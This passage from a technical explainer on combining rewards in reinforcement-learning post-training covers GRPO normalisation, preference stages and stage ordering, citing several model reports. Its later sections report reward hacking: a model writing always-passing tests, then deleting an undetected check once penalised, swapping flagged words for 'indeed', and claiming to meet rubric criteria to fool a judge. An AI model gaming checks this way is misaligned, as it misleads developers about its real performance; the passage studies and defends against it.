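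Coding products need similar penalties for habits that tests don't catch. Cursor penalises its agent for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, and rewards coding style and communication. Its developers added more rewards when they saw new habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. By *RLVP*'s reasoning, the to-do penalty would need a matching credit for completed items, because otherwise the agent could avoid the penalty by never making a list. Microsoft AI's tool-use training partly follows this approach, discouraging duplicate calls but also rewarding valid calls and, where possible, parallel ones.

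### Scales and weights

The weight a developer gives a reward term differs from the term's influence in training. Bai and colleagues show this by writing each reward as its group mean plus its standard deviation times a standardised score. GRPO subtracts the means, so a term's influence in a sum is proportional to its standard deviation within the group. In the worked example, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the penalty has one of 0.1, so correctness has five times the influence.

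When advantages are computed relative to a group of rollouts, a penalty fades as the defect disappears. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write peer reviews and authors' replies, using a reward that covers similarity to expert reviews, required structure and genuine citations. The review agent must produce five sections, including strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. A program checks its citations against the log of its literature searches to catch invented references. Once every rollout in a group has the five sections, the structure term no longer affects the advantages, but the citation term can still separate rollouts with invented references from those without.

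Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. Bai and colleagues describe this as a way to combine rewards on different scales, such as a reward model's score and a pass-or-fail test, without the one with the largest numbers dominating. But dividing a defect penalty by its standard deviation also cancels λ, the weight that kept the penalty small.

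The effect is severe for rare defects. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and the check flags one of those 8. With equal weights, the flagged correct answer gets −2.87 and a clean wrong answer gets −0.74. GDPO's final step rescales the whole batch but doesn't change this order. A single false alarm can therefore push a correct answer below every wrong one, even though the group isn't tied. Multiplying the normalised penalty by 0.2 before adding it gives +0.23 and −0.95 instead, so a developer who normalises separately should apply the weight after normalising. Cursor, like the developers of Mellum 2, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that amplifies small differences in tied groups.

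Bai and colleagues' own method, reward-decorrelated policy optimisation (RDPO), also rescales each reward so that extreme values count for less, and removes overlap between correlated rewards. For example, a looping answer is usually also a long one, so separate penalties for loops and length would partly punish the same fault twice. Bai and colleagues judge a combination partly by how close it comes to giving every reward equal influence. The worked example's sum scores 69% on this measure, although its developer deliberately made the penalty small. RDPO therefore suits several goals of similar importance better than one main goal with minor penalties.

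The results depend on the model. A smaller model trained with RDPO scored 83.6 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 78.6 with GDPO and 76.5 with GRPO. But its creative-writing score fell from 30.1 before training to 21.5, lower than with either alternative. On the full-size LongCat-Flash, the creative-writing score rose from 70.6 to 89.0 with RDPO and to 82.5 with GRPO. The researchers didn't test GDPO at that size.

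Other experiments show how hard it is to choose weights in advance. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They tested 48 configurations, scoring each diagram automatically for syntax, readability and fidelity to the description. Equal weights consistently worked best. Giving one quality more weight did not improve it, and sometimes the model settled into a narrow range of poor diagrams.

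They also compared a negative reward for invalid diagrams with a reward of zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice made no measurable difference. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the negative reward reduced the risk that the model would converge on a single template, a benefit largely unrelated to validity. A developer who copies a penalty from another laboratory's report therefore can't assume it will have the same effect on a different model, and needs at least one run without the penalty for comparison.

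## Running the preference stage and choosing its place in the order

Rule penalties can stop a model from looping or leaving formulas unclosed, but its answers may still be condescending, padded or badly organised. Developers leave those defects to the preference stage. In its style guide for this stage, Microsoft AI says the model should be warm without flattering the user, keep a professional tone unless the user asks for a playful one, and put the important information first. It should use headings only when an answer has several distinct parts. A program that counts headings couldn't decide whether an answer needs them.

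Microsoft AI also trains its model to express the right amount of confidence. A judge compares each factual answer with a reference and sorts it by whether it is right and how sure it sounds. Confident correct answers get the highest reward, hesitant correct answers get less, declining to answer is neutral, and confident wrong answers get the largest penalty. If the reward only penalised errors, the model could avoid them by making fewer claims.

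*Rufus-Air*, from Amazon, gives two reasons for adding a preference stage. Responses had grown longer during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content.

### Collecting comparisons and scoring responses

A developer first needs comparisons between responses, preferably ones written by the current model. A reward model that learned from an older model's garbled text may be little help in choosing between two fluent answers. Pairing answers that are both right or both wrong also makes sense, because the annotator's choice then can't just reflect correctness. Microsoft AI trains its reward model only on human judgements, and tests it partly on rollouts that its annotators have rated from real training runs.

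Developers can also construct difficult pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For some of their 82,000 pairs, the researchers used a weaker model's answer to the prompt as the good response, and a stronger model's answer to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt as the bad one, so the reward model couldn't rely on fluency to tell them apart. They also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but that didn't work.

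Microsoft AI's reward model reads several responses to the same prompt together and scores each from 1 to 5. Reading them side by side makes the scores easier to compare. But the model writes the scores one after another, so later scores are noisier because they also depend on the earlier ones. The developers therefore use only the first score from each run. For responses A, B and C, they run the model on the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and each response gets its score from the run in which it comes first.

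The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the top score:

R(c, y_i) = P(s_i = 5 | c, y_i, …, y_k, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

where c is the conversation so far, k is the number of responses and s_i is the score of response y_i. Suppose the model gives A a 30% chance of a 5, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, while the chances for B are 40%, 20% and 40%. A has the higher average score (4.2, compared with 4.0), but B gets the higher reward (0.4, compared with 0.3). The developers found this signal more stable than the alternatives they considered, though they give no figures. The rotation is also expensive. With eight responses, the model runs eight times and reads all eight each time.

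For style, Microsoft AI adds prompted judges that give 2 for no problems, 1 for minor ones and 0 for major ones. These coarse graders worked better than graders with finer scales or a separate rubric for each prompt. According to the developers, a coarse scale lets the judge interpret the criteria in context, which makes the judge harder for the policy to exploit. For example, if a rubric gave a point for an opening summary, the policy could add one even to a two-line reply. A judge checking for style problems in general could penalise that summary.

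A coarse scale may also help because equally good answers are more likely to receive the same score, which leaves fewer meaningless differences for GRPO to magnify. Microsoft AI doesn't give this reason, and it publishes no comparison of the graders.

Something similar happened when Rufus-Air was trained with rubrics meant to make responses more useful. In the instruction-following stage, a judge checked each response against a list of requirements, and responses became shorter during training. When the list also included optional qualities, for a total of about ten items per prompt, the policy wrote long, redundant answers to cover as many items as possible.

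### Limiting drift and keeping rules as guards

As the policy changes, it may start writing text that the reward model misjudges. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the report on a predecessor of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, describes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 in the preference stage. This is a hundred times DeepSeek's coefficient, although its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. The developers use no KL penalty on checkable tasks, where they want the model to explore.

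Wang and colleagues use no KL penalty in either kind of training. Instead, they rely on a large reward model of 72 billion parameters and use only prompts from the data it was built on, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also leave out mathematics and competitive programming, where a program gives a more reliable reward. In early experiments that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on AIME 2025 fell by 2%.

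Both teams show the reward model only the final response, not the reasoning before it. When the reasoning never ends, Wang and colleagues instead give the reward model the whole unfinished text, which it usually scores low. Because outputs in this stage can't exceed 12,000 tokens, this discourages long reasoning without a separate length penalty.

A reward model that isn't given the reasoning can't detect mixed languages in it, so Wang and colleagues keep a rule that penalises them. If the prompt is entirely in English and any part of the output contains tokens from another language, the reward is 10 points below the lowest score in the batch.

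This rule can have a large effect on the other rollouts. Suppose seven clean rollouts for a prompt score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the lowest score in the batch is −5. If the eighth rollout contains a Chinese word, its reward is −15 and its advantage is −2.52, while the clean rollouts get advantages between −0.12 and +0.84. If the eighth rollout were also clean and scored 3, the advantages would range from −1.60 to +1.60. One Chinese word therefore removes most of the difference in advantage between the best and worst clean rollouts, so the model learns little from that group except to avoid the word.

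Wang and colleagues penalise the same defect again in their mathematics stage, where mixed-language reasoning earns −1. A correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a correct answer whose reasoning contains a stray Chinese word scores lower than a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English. Applying the rule in both stages is not necessary under the principle, and the penalty is much larger than it would be under the principle.

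Microsoft AI also values rules in this stage because they are harder to exploit and remain more stable when the model trains on the same prompts several times. Many of these rules check whether a reply follows an explicit request, such as to write a single paragraph.

A noisy judge may also call for a change to GRPO itself. The Rufus-Air developers tested this in their search stage, where a judge gives partial credit and doesn't always give the same answer the same verdict. They compared two runs that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation. The score on held-out questions rose from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it, and the run without it led at every matched evaluation. This is direct evidence that GRPO's rescaling can do harm when a judge supplies the reward, although it comes from one pair of runs on factual questions rather than style.

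### Preferences last

*Rufus-Air* puts the preference stage at the end, after fine-tuning and six stages of reinforcement learning. The developers order stages by how easily the policy could exploit the reward, to limit how long it trains on a reward it might exploit. This doesn't always put rule-based rewards first. The instruction-following stage uses a judge but runs before two agent stages with rule-based rewards, because the model already follows instructions fairly well and so has little room to exploit the judge. The developers add that running the preference stage late doesn't protect earlier gains, since it updates the same parameters.

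They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to what the model currently writes. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. To choose the prompts, they considered three public preference datasets, removed pairs with missing, empty or degenerate responses, and scored the rest with the reward model.

| Dataset | Pairs after filtering | Average score, chosen response | Average score, rejected response | Average length of chosen response (tokens) |
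|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

HelpSteer3 looks best in this table because the reward model separates its chosen and rejected responses most clearly. But in training, the reward model could not score the policy's answers to HelpSteer3's more complex prompts well. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Agent prompts and prompts with complicated instructions were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met all the constraints.

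The developers settled on the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, whose stored responses are short. Training on the unfiltered set had noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following.

HelpSteer3 shows that a reward model can perform well on stored pairs and still give poor guidance during training. When Wang and colleagues compared reward models, increasing the size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 92.0 to 95.2, and the larger models were less easily swayed by style. But here too, the highest-scoring model didn't always produce the best-aligned policy. A developer should therefore try a short training run before trusting either a reward model or a set of prompts.

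The Skywork scores are unbounded, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. The Rufus-Air developers used the raw score with a linear penalty for overlong responses. The penalty applies only when the raw score is positive, so if every response to a prompt scores below zero, none is penalised for length.

The released model comes from iteration 29 of this run. The table shows results on either side of the preference stage.

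| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench, instruction following | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BrowseComp, web search | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0, web search | 54.0 | 51.4 |

The gains are where the developers wanted them. The improvement is more convincing than DeepSeek's because the model that judged Arena-Hard did not also supply the preference signal. However, the developers tracked the reward model's scores on the Arena-Hard prompts throughout the run. If those scores influenced which checkpoint they released, the benchmark was not fully independent.

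Creative writing improved most but remained a weakness. GLM-4.5-Air, the official model trained from the same base, scores 60.3. The Rufus-Air developers haven't tried a reward model designed for style.

The losses are small. The AIME 2024 score fell by less than half a problem out of 30. The developers don't attribute the 2.6-point drop on Seal-0 to any one stage, but the preference stage was the only training between the two measurements. That drop could still be chance, since two evaluations of the same released model on AIME 2025 gave 90.0 and 88.3. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 67.8 to 65.6 over the search and preference stages together, and it's unclear which stage caused the drop.

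### Preferences first

Wang and colleagues instead train on preferences immediately after fine-tuning, then on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. They had originally put mathematics and programming before preferences, but changed the order after finding that preference training reduced rambling and repetition, which let the model finish more of its reasoning within the token limit. Mathematics training also started from a stronger model and needed fewer steps.

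The scores for the 14-billion-parameter model support this account.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After preference stage | After instruction stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
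| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

The preference stage contained no programming prompts, yet it produced 9.2 of the 11.5 points the model gained on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that preference training does more than polish the prose. Part of the gain may come from the 12,000-token limit, which also encourages shorter reasoning, and these scores don't separate the two effects.

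Most of the improvement on ArenaHard survived the later stages. Wang and colleagues offer several reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so earlier habits keep appearing and are rewarded if still useful. Reducing verbosity helps in almost every domain. They also keep the prompts for different stages distinct and move from general tasks to specialised ones. They expect more forgetting when two rewards conflict, as when one stage rewards brief answers and the next rewards detailed reasoning.

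The preference stage had the serious side effect of lowering the IFEval score by 13.6 points. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits and required keywords. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the training and test prompts, and to a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict instructions. Preference training can therefore worsen a rule-checkable defect. Because the preference stage came first, a later stage could still repair the damage.

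The repair needed judgement as well as rules. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only compliance, the model became less aligned with human preferences, because a terrible 300-word summary still satisfies a 300-word limit. For models that always reason before answering, they therefore added the reward model's score whenever a response obeyed all its instructions:

r = 1 + sigmoid(R̂) if the response obeys every instruction, otherwise r = 0

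Here R̂ is the reward model's score after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A compliant response earns between 1 and 2, depending on its quality.

Their 8-billion-parameter model can answer with or without written reasoning, but in this stage they trained it only to answer directly, using only the rules. IFEval rose from 50.1 to 90.4, while ArenaHard fell from 90.1 to 88.0. They report much worse results from putting the instruction stage before the preference stage, but give no scores.

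### Mixed batches and merged specialists

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* reports that running preference training last slightly weakened the reasoning ability the model had gained on checkable tasks, and notes that another team had seen the same pattern in its reasoning models. The revised final stage mixed the two kinds of training, with both preference and checkable prompts in every batch. If a change makes replies more pleasant but causes mathematical errors, the checkable prompts can counteract it in the same update. The paper says this preserved the gains from both kinds of training, but gives no scores for either version.

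This arrangement mixes prompts rather than rewards. A program still determines the reward for a mathematics answer, and the reward model determines the reward for a reply to an ordinary request. This avoids much of the ambiguity of adding a judge's score to a correctness reward. DeepSeek used a similar mixture in the last steps of R1's training.

There are good practical reasons to use separate stages instead of mixing domains, even if the judge is perfectly accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that a program can check a mathematics answer almost immediately, but checking code is much slower because the code has to be run. If one batch contains both, the update has to wait for the slower checks. Separate stages also let developers choose a different output limit and learning schedule for each domain.

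Microsoft AI postpones the choice by training three specialists from the same starting point, one for science and competitive programming, one for agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tunes a single model on their outputs. For the first two specialists, it keeps several correct rollouts per problem and removes only degenerate reasoning. It selects the helpfulness specialist's outputs more strictly, using judges and simple automatic filters to check style, structure and known defects as well as correctness. This selection can still remove defects that remain after both the penalties and preference training, before the final model learns from them.

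The developers balanced the fine-tuning data by number of examples rather than number of tokens. Helpfulness and safety data make up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning about science and code takes far more text. They found that this imbalance did not harm helpfulness or safety.

After the merger, Microsoft AI runs a light stage of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals, so it also ends with preferences. It had the same problem as NAVER Cloud. Reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse unless the developers kept some science and coding problems in the mixture and allowed outputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They don't publish how much worse it got.

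A short output limit during preference training may be one cause of the damage, because it may teach the model to stop reasoning early on problems that need more work. Wang and colleagues could use a 12,000-token limit because their model's mathematics and programming stages came later, with limits of up to 40,000 tokens in mathematics.

### Judging and checking in one loop

Other researchers question the need for separate stages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce RLR3, in which programs and a judge score the same rollouts. They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, and they decide separately for each criterion, rather than once for the whole task, whether a program can check it.

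If a criterion concerns the time on a clock, for example, a language model finds the time stated in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. If the criterion depends on meaning, the same language model judges the response and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The model never receives the image, and when extracting a value it doesn't receive the correct one either. Otherwise it might supply an answer the response left out. Repetition loops and mixed languages reduce the whole reward to zero.

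The experiments compared this method with ordinary training on verifiable rewards, using three datasets. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks. Before training, the model averaged 73.5.

| Training data | Verifiable rewards only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Yu and colleagues reported each run's checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so both columns are probably a little too high. RLR3 still scored higher on all three datasets, and there is no sign that including a judge harmed accuracy.

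The benefit of the program's check showed only when they also tested the scoring model on responses designed to fool it. Removing the check hardly changed accuracy on ordinary responses (95.0% with it, 95.3% without). But the scorer then wrongly gave credit to 15.1% of responses with no final answer, up from 11.5%, and to 21.2% of adversarial responses, up from 18.0%.

The program wasn't a complete defence, because it could check only what the language model extracted. On adversarial responses, the criteria with a program check had a false-positive rate of 21.4%, compared with 13.7% for those left to the judge. Yu and colleagues' results support using rules wherever possible, but not moving judgement to another stage. However, the rubrics mostly concern facts and reasoning, and the benchmarks test whether answers are correct, so a judge of tone might behave differently.

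*Behavioral Self-Rewarding* gives the judge a narrower task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that fix software bugs. After the tests have run, the model being trained compares pairs of its own attempts at the same bug, using only pairs in which both passed or both failed. It picks the better attempt and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model turns these preferences into a score for each attempt.

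The reward is then

R = R_test + a · q

where R_test is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, q is the attempt's rescaled score between −1 and 1, and a limits the judge's influence. In the main experiments, a was 0.15 for failures and 0 for passes. Every passing attempt therefore earned 1, and every failing one earned between −0.15 and 0.15. However badly the judge performs, it can't rank a failure above a success.

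The method can still exaggerate small differences between failures. It first standardises the judge's scores within each group and sets those close to the average to zero. It then centres the rest on their own average and rescales them, so the most extreme usually has a size of 1. If a group contains only two failed attempts, for example, one gets a bonus of about 0.15 and the other an equal penalty, however slight the judge's preference.

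| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified: tests only | With the judge | SWE-bench-Live: tests only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The judge's ranking seems to matter. With random bonuses and penalties of the same size, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 30.9 on SWE-bench Verified after 270 steps, no better than with tests alone. The result for the larger model is less certain, because its baseline score had a standard deviation of 1.7 over three evaluation runs. The judge also saw a correct fix for each bug, an aid that a judge of style would lack.

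In the experiment most relevant to removing defects, Wu and colleagues ranked only the passing attempts, and the judge looked for brittle or unnecessary changes in them. The average rose from 31.0 to 32.0, but the share of bugs the model fixed at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Most of the method's benefit therefore came from recognising progress in failed attempts, and there is little evidence that it improved solutions that were already correct.

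### Comparing the orders

No team appears to have published a controlled comparison between training a model on several rewards together and training the same model on those rewards in sequence. Yu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compare their methods with training on verifiable rewards alone, so their results don't show what would happen if the judge were introduced in a later stage. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* reports switching from a sequence to a mixture, and Wang and colleagues tried other sequences, but neither paper gives scores for the rejected arrangements.

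The two most detailed reports also differ in much more than the order of their stages.

| | *Rufus-Air* | *Nemotron-Cascade* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 106 billion parameters, 12 billion active at a time | 8 and 14 billion parameters |
| Place of the preference stage | After six other stages of reinforcement learning | First stage of reinforcement learning |
| Reward model | 8 billion parameters, trained by others | 72 billion parameters, trained by the team |
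| Length of the preference stage | 29 iterations | About 800 steps |
| Prompts | Filtered HH-RLHF prompts | Prompts from the reward model's own data, without mathematics or competitive programming |

*Rufus-Air* lost little by running preference training last, but that stage was short. *Nemotron-Cascade* gained a lot by running it first, but its models initially tended to ramble and its reward model was much larger. A developer whose model often runs out of tokens before it answers has a good reason to try preference training early. With a weaker reward model, it is safer to keep the stage short and late, and to include some checkable problems in every batch if reasoning starts to get worse.

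## How the division fails and how failure shows

Penalising a defect may only change its form, but every arrangement described so far relies on the penalty removing it. If a check detects some versions of a bad behaviour but misses others that still raise the reward, training favours the versions it misses.

### The version the check misses

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this using an arithmetic game. An 8-billion-parameter model receives a few numbers and has to combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It returns two short programs, a solution and a test of that solution, and earns the full reward if the solution passes the test. The model can therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the part of the test that checks the numbers, or swapping in an easier problem.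 A monitoring program detects only the always-passing test.

Without a penalty, the model learned to use the always-passing test in most attempts. With a penalty on every attempt that the monitor flagged, the model stopped using that test entirely and instead deleted the number check in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

Before reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning that made cheating slightly more common, the model already used the undetected trick, deleting the check, in 1.6% of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, about 23% of groups would contain at least one deletion. Each successful deletion earned the full reward, and the penalty removed the main behaviour competing with it.

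A smaller experiment involved a defect closer to one of style. A 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the reward added 0.1 for each of four emphasis words. The monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". With a penalty on flagged answers, the model consistently wrote "indeed". GRPO magnifies small reward differences within groups of otherwise tied answers, which helps explain why such a small bonus was enough.

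This failure looks like success in the training logs, because the share of flagged rollouts falls to zero while the reward rises. Ward and colleagues ranked their trained models using only what a developer could observe, the training reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating. Among the models trained with conventional methods, the top-ranked one had been trained with a penalty and cheated in 28% of attempts. To notice the problem, a developer needs a second check that never influences the reward. If the reward penalises identical paragraphs, the developer could also log how much the text shrinks when compressed, which would still reveal copies that differ by one word.

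The researchers' alternative, *gradient routing*, uses the monitor without changing the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding a flag. They add two small sets of new parameters to the model and keep both active while it practises the game. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, but flagged rollouts update only the second. After training, the researchers delete the second set, which removes much of what the model learned about cheating.

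After the deletion, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before. When every rollout updated both sets and one was then deleted, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the low cheating rate depended on the routing.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, and they don't estimate how often penalties fail in ordinary training. Their monitors were also programs, not judges. With routing, the model often learned the main task less well than with a penalty. In one toy environment, when the researchers swapped the words the monitor could detect with those it couldn't, the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

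The failure also requires a defect that raises the model's reward. Deleting the number check earned a reward that the model might otherwise have missed, but repeating a paragraph seldom makes a mathematics answer correct. A few blind spots are therefore less risky in a penalty for repetition than in a penalty for cheating. They are riskier in a penalty for padding wherever a judge gives long answers higher scores.

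### Better by the rubric, worse as an answer

A rubric can fail even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, because the reward ignores whatever the rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that a judge marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

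The same panel then compared answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubrics. The table shows the panel's average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the medical model trained with the stronger judge.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
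| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewards an answer for containing content such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length and made more false claims. The researchers present the link between the weighting and these changes as a correlation, since they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

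A stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality but did not eliminate it. Across all the runs, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Language models produced all these ratings, and the instructions for the rubric-free comparison may have favoured the original model. They required the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it specifically penalises the weakness that training produced. The lower scores for factual correctness are harder to dismiss, because the researchers also counted the false claims separately.

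Rising length is the easiest warning sign to check, though it doesn't distinguish a weak judge from a poor rubric. To detect a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues take the criteria the judge has newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and calculate the weighted share that all three panel members reject. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

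They also propose a measure that needs no panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program then compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

Both terms are averages per token. Δ is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising past that point, so it gave no indication that training should stop.

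However, Δ is measured against the rubric, so it can't expose a bad rubric. With the stronger judge, Δ kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubrics. A developer therefore also needs occasional comparisons of whole answers, without a list of criteria. The researchers suggest adding criteria for what to avoid, or revising rubrics during training, but they tested neither.

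### Habits that a reward model breeds

Whole-answer comparisons can also create defects if a policy trains for too long against a reward model that learned from them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either counselling conversations or short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' choices.

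With only the reward model to guide it, the counsellor went from opening almost no replies with "Okay" to opening about 60% of them that way. By the end of the story training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum used as the source of the story prompts grew from 1% to 59%.

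The researchers' method, Dynalize, looks for such habits while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, along with their reward-model scores and the penalties already in force. It looks for undesirable patterns among the rollouts that training is about to reinforce. If it finds one in at least two groups, it writes a short description, which becomes a new penalty. A smaller model then judges every rollout against the whole list, and the reward becomes

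r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of penalties that the rollout triggers)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. When no sampled rollout in a step triggers a penalty, the system retires it. Of the 20 penalties that the counselling run produced, several rare habits vanished within a few steps. The commonest ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed in force.

| Benchmark | Training reward | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
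|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval, counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval, counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also assigned these MindEval scores, which could have biased them towards the penalised version. But when another model, Kimi-K3, judged the same counselling runs, the final score was 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without them.

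The warning sign here is a reward-model score that keeps rising while an outside benchmark score falls. On MindEval, the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 near the end of training. Developers without a suitable benchmark could count how often the most common openings, endings and unusual words appear in each checkpoint's outputs.

Correcting the reward model did not help for long. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new comparisons based on the habits they had found, added them to the original set of roughly 30,000, and retrained the reward model. The policy trained against it still got worse on MindEval while its reward rose, and most of the habits it developed were new. Training the policy on multi-turn conversations, so that the reward model had access to its earlier replies, did not prevent the problem either.

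### Turning a judged penalty into a program

In Dynalize, a judge applies every penalty, even for a defect as simple as an opening word. This is convenient because the list of penalised habits changes every few steps, but the judge has to read every rollout. Once a habit has been on the list for a while, a developer could consider whether a program can penalise it instead.

For "Okay", the program is a single string comparison. For "galactic", it also has to check whether the user asked for science fiction. Another counselling habit, packing several questions into one, is harder to detect with a program. Counting question marks would miss "How did you sleep, and have you eaten today?", which has only one, so that penalty should stay with the judge.

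Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless in a single conversation but becomes a defect when most replies do it. Penalising every occurrence overcorrects by pushing the rate towards zero. A judge that reads one reply at a time can't measure the share of replies that open this way, but a program could measure it across a batch and reduce the reward only when it exceeds a limit, say 5%.

A program also makes sense only if it is hard for the model to evade. A model that can't write "Okay" may write "Alright" just as often, which repeats the "indeed" problem. Counting whichever opening is currently most common, instead of a fixed word, would prevent this.

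A simple program is sometimes more useful for detecting a defect than for penalising it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with rubrics and a judge. One model learned to claim that its answers met the rubric, with sentences such as "The response meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it credit for content that was missing. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the researchers told the judge not to accept such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A penalty on the keywords might only have taught the model to make the same claims in other words. Correcting the judge was safer because it removed the reward for these claims.

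### The right detector with the wrong update

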